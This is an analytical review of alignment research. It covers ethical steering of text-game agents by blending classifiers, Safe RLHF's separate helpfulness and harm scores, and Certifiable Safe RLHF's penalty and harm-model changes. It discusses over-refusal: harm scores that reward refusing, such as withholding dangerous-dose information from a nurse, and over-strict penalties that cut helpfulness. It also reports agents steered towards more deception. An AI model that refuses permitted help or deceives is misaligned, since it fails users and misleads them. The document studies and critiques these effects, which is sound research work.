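Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents towards fewer violations, and also towards more violations to test how much control the method gives. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and violations on a scale where an agent that acts at random averages 100. Apart from the first row, each figure is an average over agents that each targeted a single attribute.

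| α | Points, steered towards fewer violations | Violations | Points, steered towards more violations | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trained agent) | 29.7 | 162.1 | 29.7 | 162.1 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 19.3 | 107.8 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 17.1 | 109.3 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 15.6 | 109.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 14.4 | 109.8 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | – | – |

The largest change comes between the first two rows, and the direction of the ethical steering can explain very little of it. At α = 0.2, violations fall by about a third whether the classifiers push the agent towards good conduct or away from it. Agents steered to deceive more still deceived less than the original agent, scoring 111 against 142. Mujtaba and colleagues credit blending at α = 0.5 with a 62-point reduction in violations, but violations also fell by about 52 points when agents were steered in the wrong direction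 at α = 0.4 and 0.6.

Blending may simply make the agent more random. A random agent earns 12 points and commits 100 violations, and the blended agents all move towards those figures. If the blended agents sample actions from their own probabilities, a fairer baseline would be an agent at α = 0 that does the same. The original averages also depend heavily on particular games. For instance, the trained agent's trespassing score averages 197 across games, with a standard deviation of 325.

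Ethical steering has a clearer effect on the attribute that the classifier targets. As α rises from 0.2 to 0.8, deception falls gradually from 92 to 71 in agents steered against it and rises from 111 to 159 in agents steered towards it. Other attributes change less regularly. Killing, for example, goes from 104 to 90, up to 99 and then down to 74, which could be noise. Mujtaba and colleagues ran each agent ten times, but the ranges they publish measure differences between attributes or games, not how much a second agent trained in the same way would differ.

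When retested in these ten games, the agent with the artificial conscience earned 27.7 points with 105.7 violations. Blending at α = 0.2 produced almost the same number of violations but only 19.2 points. On these averages, a fixed penalty during training reduced the agent's score far less. The advantage of blending is that the designer can change α without retraining.

However, anyone else who controls the agent's choices can change α. When the team steered the agent with the conscience towards deception at α = 0.8, its score rose from 98 to 162, higher than that of the agent with no ethical training. A weight that works during training does not protect against an owner who adds a classifier afterwards.

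### When one violation replaces another

Reducing one kind of violation often reduces others. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tend to rise and fall together. This is partly because the benchmark also counts every killing as physical harm.

Agents that kill and physically harm others less tend to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often let the player lie or sneak past an opponent instead of fighting. Most people would consider lying instead of killing an improvement, but a simple count of violations gives the two equal weight.

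With several targets, the method averages the classifiers' probabilities, which gives each kind of violation the same weight. Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would often need unequal weights. Choosing those weights raises the same problem of exchange rates as any other ethical reward, and α can't solve it because it only sets how much the average counts relative to success in the game.

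### What the classifiers get wrong

The classifiers have an average accuracy of 88.8%, which overstates how well they work because violations are rare. The classifier for killing finds 94% of killings, but according to its published scores, only about 11% of the actions it flags involve killing. For unfairness, that share is about 1%. Mujtaba and colleagues accept these false alarms to miss fewer violations.

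They also tested an "oracle" agent that uses the benchmark's own labels to avoid violations. The gap between this agent and one at α = 1 helps to separate errors in the ethical score from the effect of the weight, since at α = 1 the desire for points plays no part:

| Targeted violation | Trained agent | Classifier alone (α = 1) | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 142 | 65 | 34 |
| Killing | 162 | 50 | 30 |
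| Unfairness | 172 | 90 | 23 |

Giving ethics more weight could not close these gaps, because they come from the classifiers or from how the agent turns their scores into choices. The gap is largest for unfairness, which also has the least accurate classifier. Mujtaba and colleagues likewise blame poor classifiers for the weaker trade-offs they found on unfairness and killing.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

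Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model to be both helpful and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. A single preference can obscure a conflict between the two goals, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful.

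In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained a separate scoring model on each set of comparisons. The helpfulness score $R$ corresponds to the individual reward, and the harm score $C$ corresponds to an ethical penalty.

Harmlessness is much narrower than morality. Annotators labelled an answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, so a model can score well by refusing to answer. For example, a model that refuses to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous may score as harmless even if the refusal puts the patient at risk.

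The team compared two ways of combining the scores. The first trained the model on $R - \nu C$ with a fixed weight ν of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The second used the Lagrangian method, which raises the weight while average harm is above a limit and lowers it once harm falls below that limit. The two lowest fixed weights made the model put too much emphasis on helpfulness, and the three highest made it put too much on harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adaptive weight.

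A fixed weight could still match the adaptive one. The seven weights tested are far apart, and the discussion of them doesn't mention repeated training runs. In theory, once an adaptive weight has settled, a policy that is best under it is also among the best under a fixed weight of the same value. The adaptive method's advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or from finding a value that the team didn't try.

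### Why the change looks gradual

Training normally includes a further term that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. This term can turn a sudden switch into a slope. Suppose a model is at first equally likely to answer a dangerous question or refuse. Answering earns 3 more points for helpfulness and adds 1 point of harm. If β is the strength of the further term, the trained model answers with probability

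$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3-w)/\beta}}$$

This probability falls gradually as the weight rises only if the designer keeps the model close to its starting point. At β = 1, it falls from 88% at a weight of 1 to 50% at a weight of 3 and 12% at a weight of 5. At β = 0.1, it falls from 99.3% at a weight of 2.5 to 0.7% at a weight of 3.5.

Averaging over many questions also hides sudden changes. If the model switches its answer to each question at a different point, its average score can change smoothly even though each answer changes abruptly. The park robot showed a similar pattern when it could tell ten crossings apart.

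More recent studies mostly report gradual changes in average scores. In *Beyond Compromise* (2026), the distributions of helpfulness and harmlessness scores shifted steadily as the weights moved from one extreme to the other. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) varied the limit on harm instead of the weight, and looser limits lowered harmlessness and raised helpfulness. *PEO* (2025) blended a helpful model with a harmless one, which produced a consistent range of trade-offs between the two qualities.

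Individual answers can stay the same over part of this range. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives sample answers to two questions at harmlessness weights of 0.5 and 0.8. At both weights, the model refused a request for explicit content and recommended an apology to a user who had treated somebody badly. Only the tone of the advice changed. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the effect of a weight depends on the question.

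Some methods now set the balance when the model answers, as blending does in the text games. *PARM* (2025) lets the user supply the weights with each request. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how it generates its answer.

Most of these studies also rely on models to score the results. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), for example, treats larger scoring models as the standard because human raters are expensive. If the scores are wrong, actual harm may not follow the smooth curve on such a chart. The same error can also affect several studies, since *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a harm model from the project that produced Safe RLHF.

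### Changing the score and the penalty separately

The most direct evidence on whether the score or the weight matters more comes from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They made two changes to Safe RLHF. They replaced its harm model with one that learns from labels of safe and unsafe answers instead of comparisons, and they replaced the adaptive weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds a limit $d$:

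$$\max_{\pi}\; V_R - \lambda \max(0,\; V_C - d)$$

The algebra resembles that of the Civility Game, with $V_R$ as the average helpfulness score and $V_C$ as the average harm score. If some policy meets the limit on average harm, and average helpfulness can vary by at most $M$ points, then the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $M/\lambda$. The bound covers only the average, so a model can still give some very harmful answers.

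The team then tested each change on its own and both together, with people judging the answers:

| Harm model | Penalty | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Adaptive | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Original | Fixed, above the limit only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed, above the limit only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the harm model raised the share of safe answers by 11.3 percentage points, changing only the penalty raised it by 6.3, and changing both raised it by 29.6, far more than the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that the harm score mattered more than the penalty, but a better score helps much more when the penalty is also suitable. The evidence is limited because Pandit and colleagues tested their own method on their own set of questions and reported the percentages without a range across repeated runs.

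This result need not contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that an adaptive weight works better than a fixed one. Their fixed weights penalised harm however little of it remained. The new penalty disappears once average harm is within the limit, and the adaptive weight shrinks when the model meets its limit. The better method in both studies therefore reduces the penalty when the model is safe enough, so when the penalty applies may matter more than whether its weight is fixed.

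The old harm model's main fault seems to be false alarms. On 1,000 test answers, Pandit and colleagues found that it caught all 534 unsafe ones but flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model missed 8 unsafe answers and flagged 22 safe ones. The old model was therefore right 58% of the time, whereas Dai and colleagues reported about 86% for their combined model. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different cut-offs.

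Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to training on comparisons. When people compare two safe answers, they have to rank one as more harmful, and the model may learn to score it as unsafe. They argue that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels, because five answers have only five labels but form ten pairs. However, Dai and colleagues' published formula uses both answers' labels in every pair, so the labels also count more often as the number of pairs grows. The false alarms may have another cause, such as alarming words in harmless answers.

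A larger penalty doesn't correct such errors and can worsen their effects. With λ fixed at 30, every test answer from the new method fell within the safe region by the method's own harm score, but many became less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, more unsafe answers remained. This comparison changes both the size of the penalty and whether it adapts, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Pandit and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to overly strict penalties on borderline answers. In theory, once average harm is within the limit, a larger λ should not change the best policy any further, so the loss probably comes from how the model learns.
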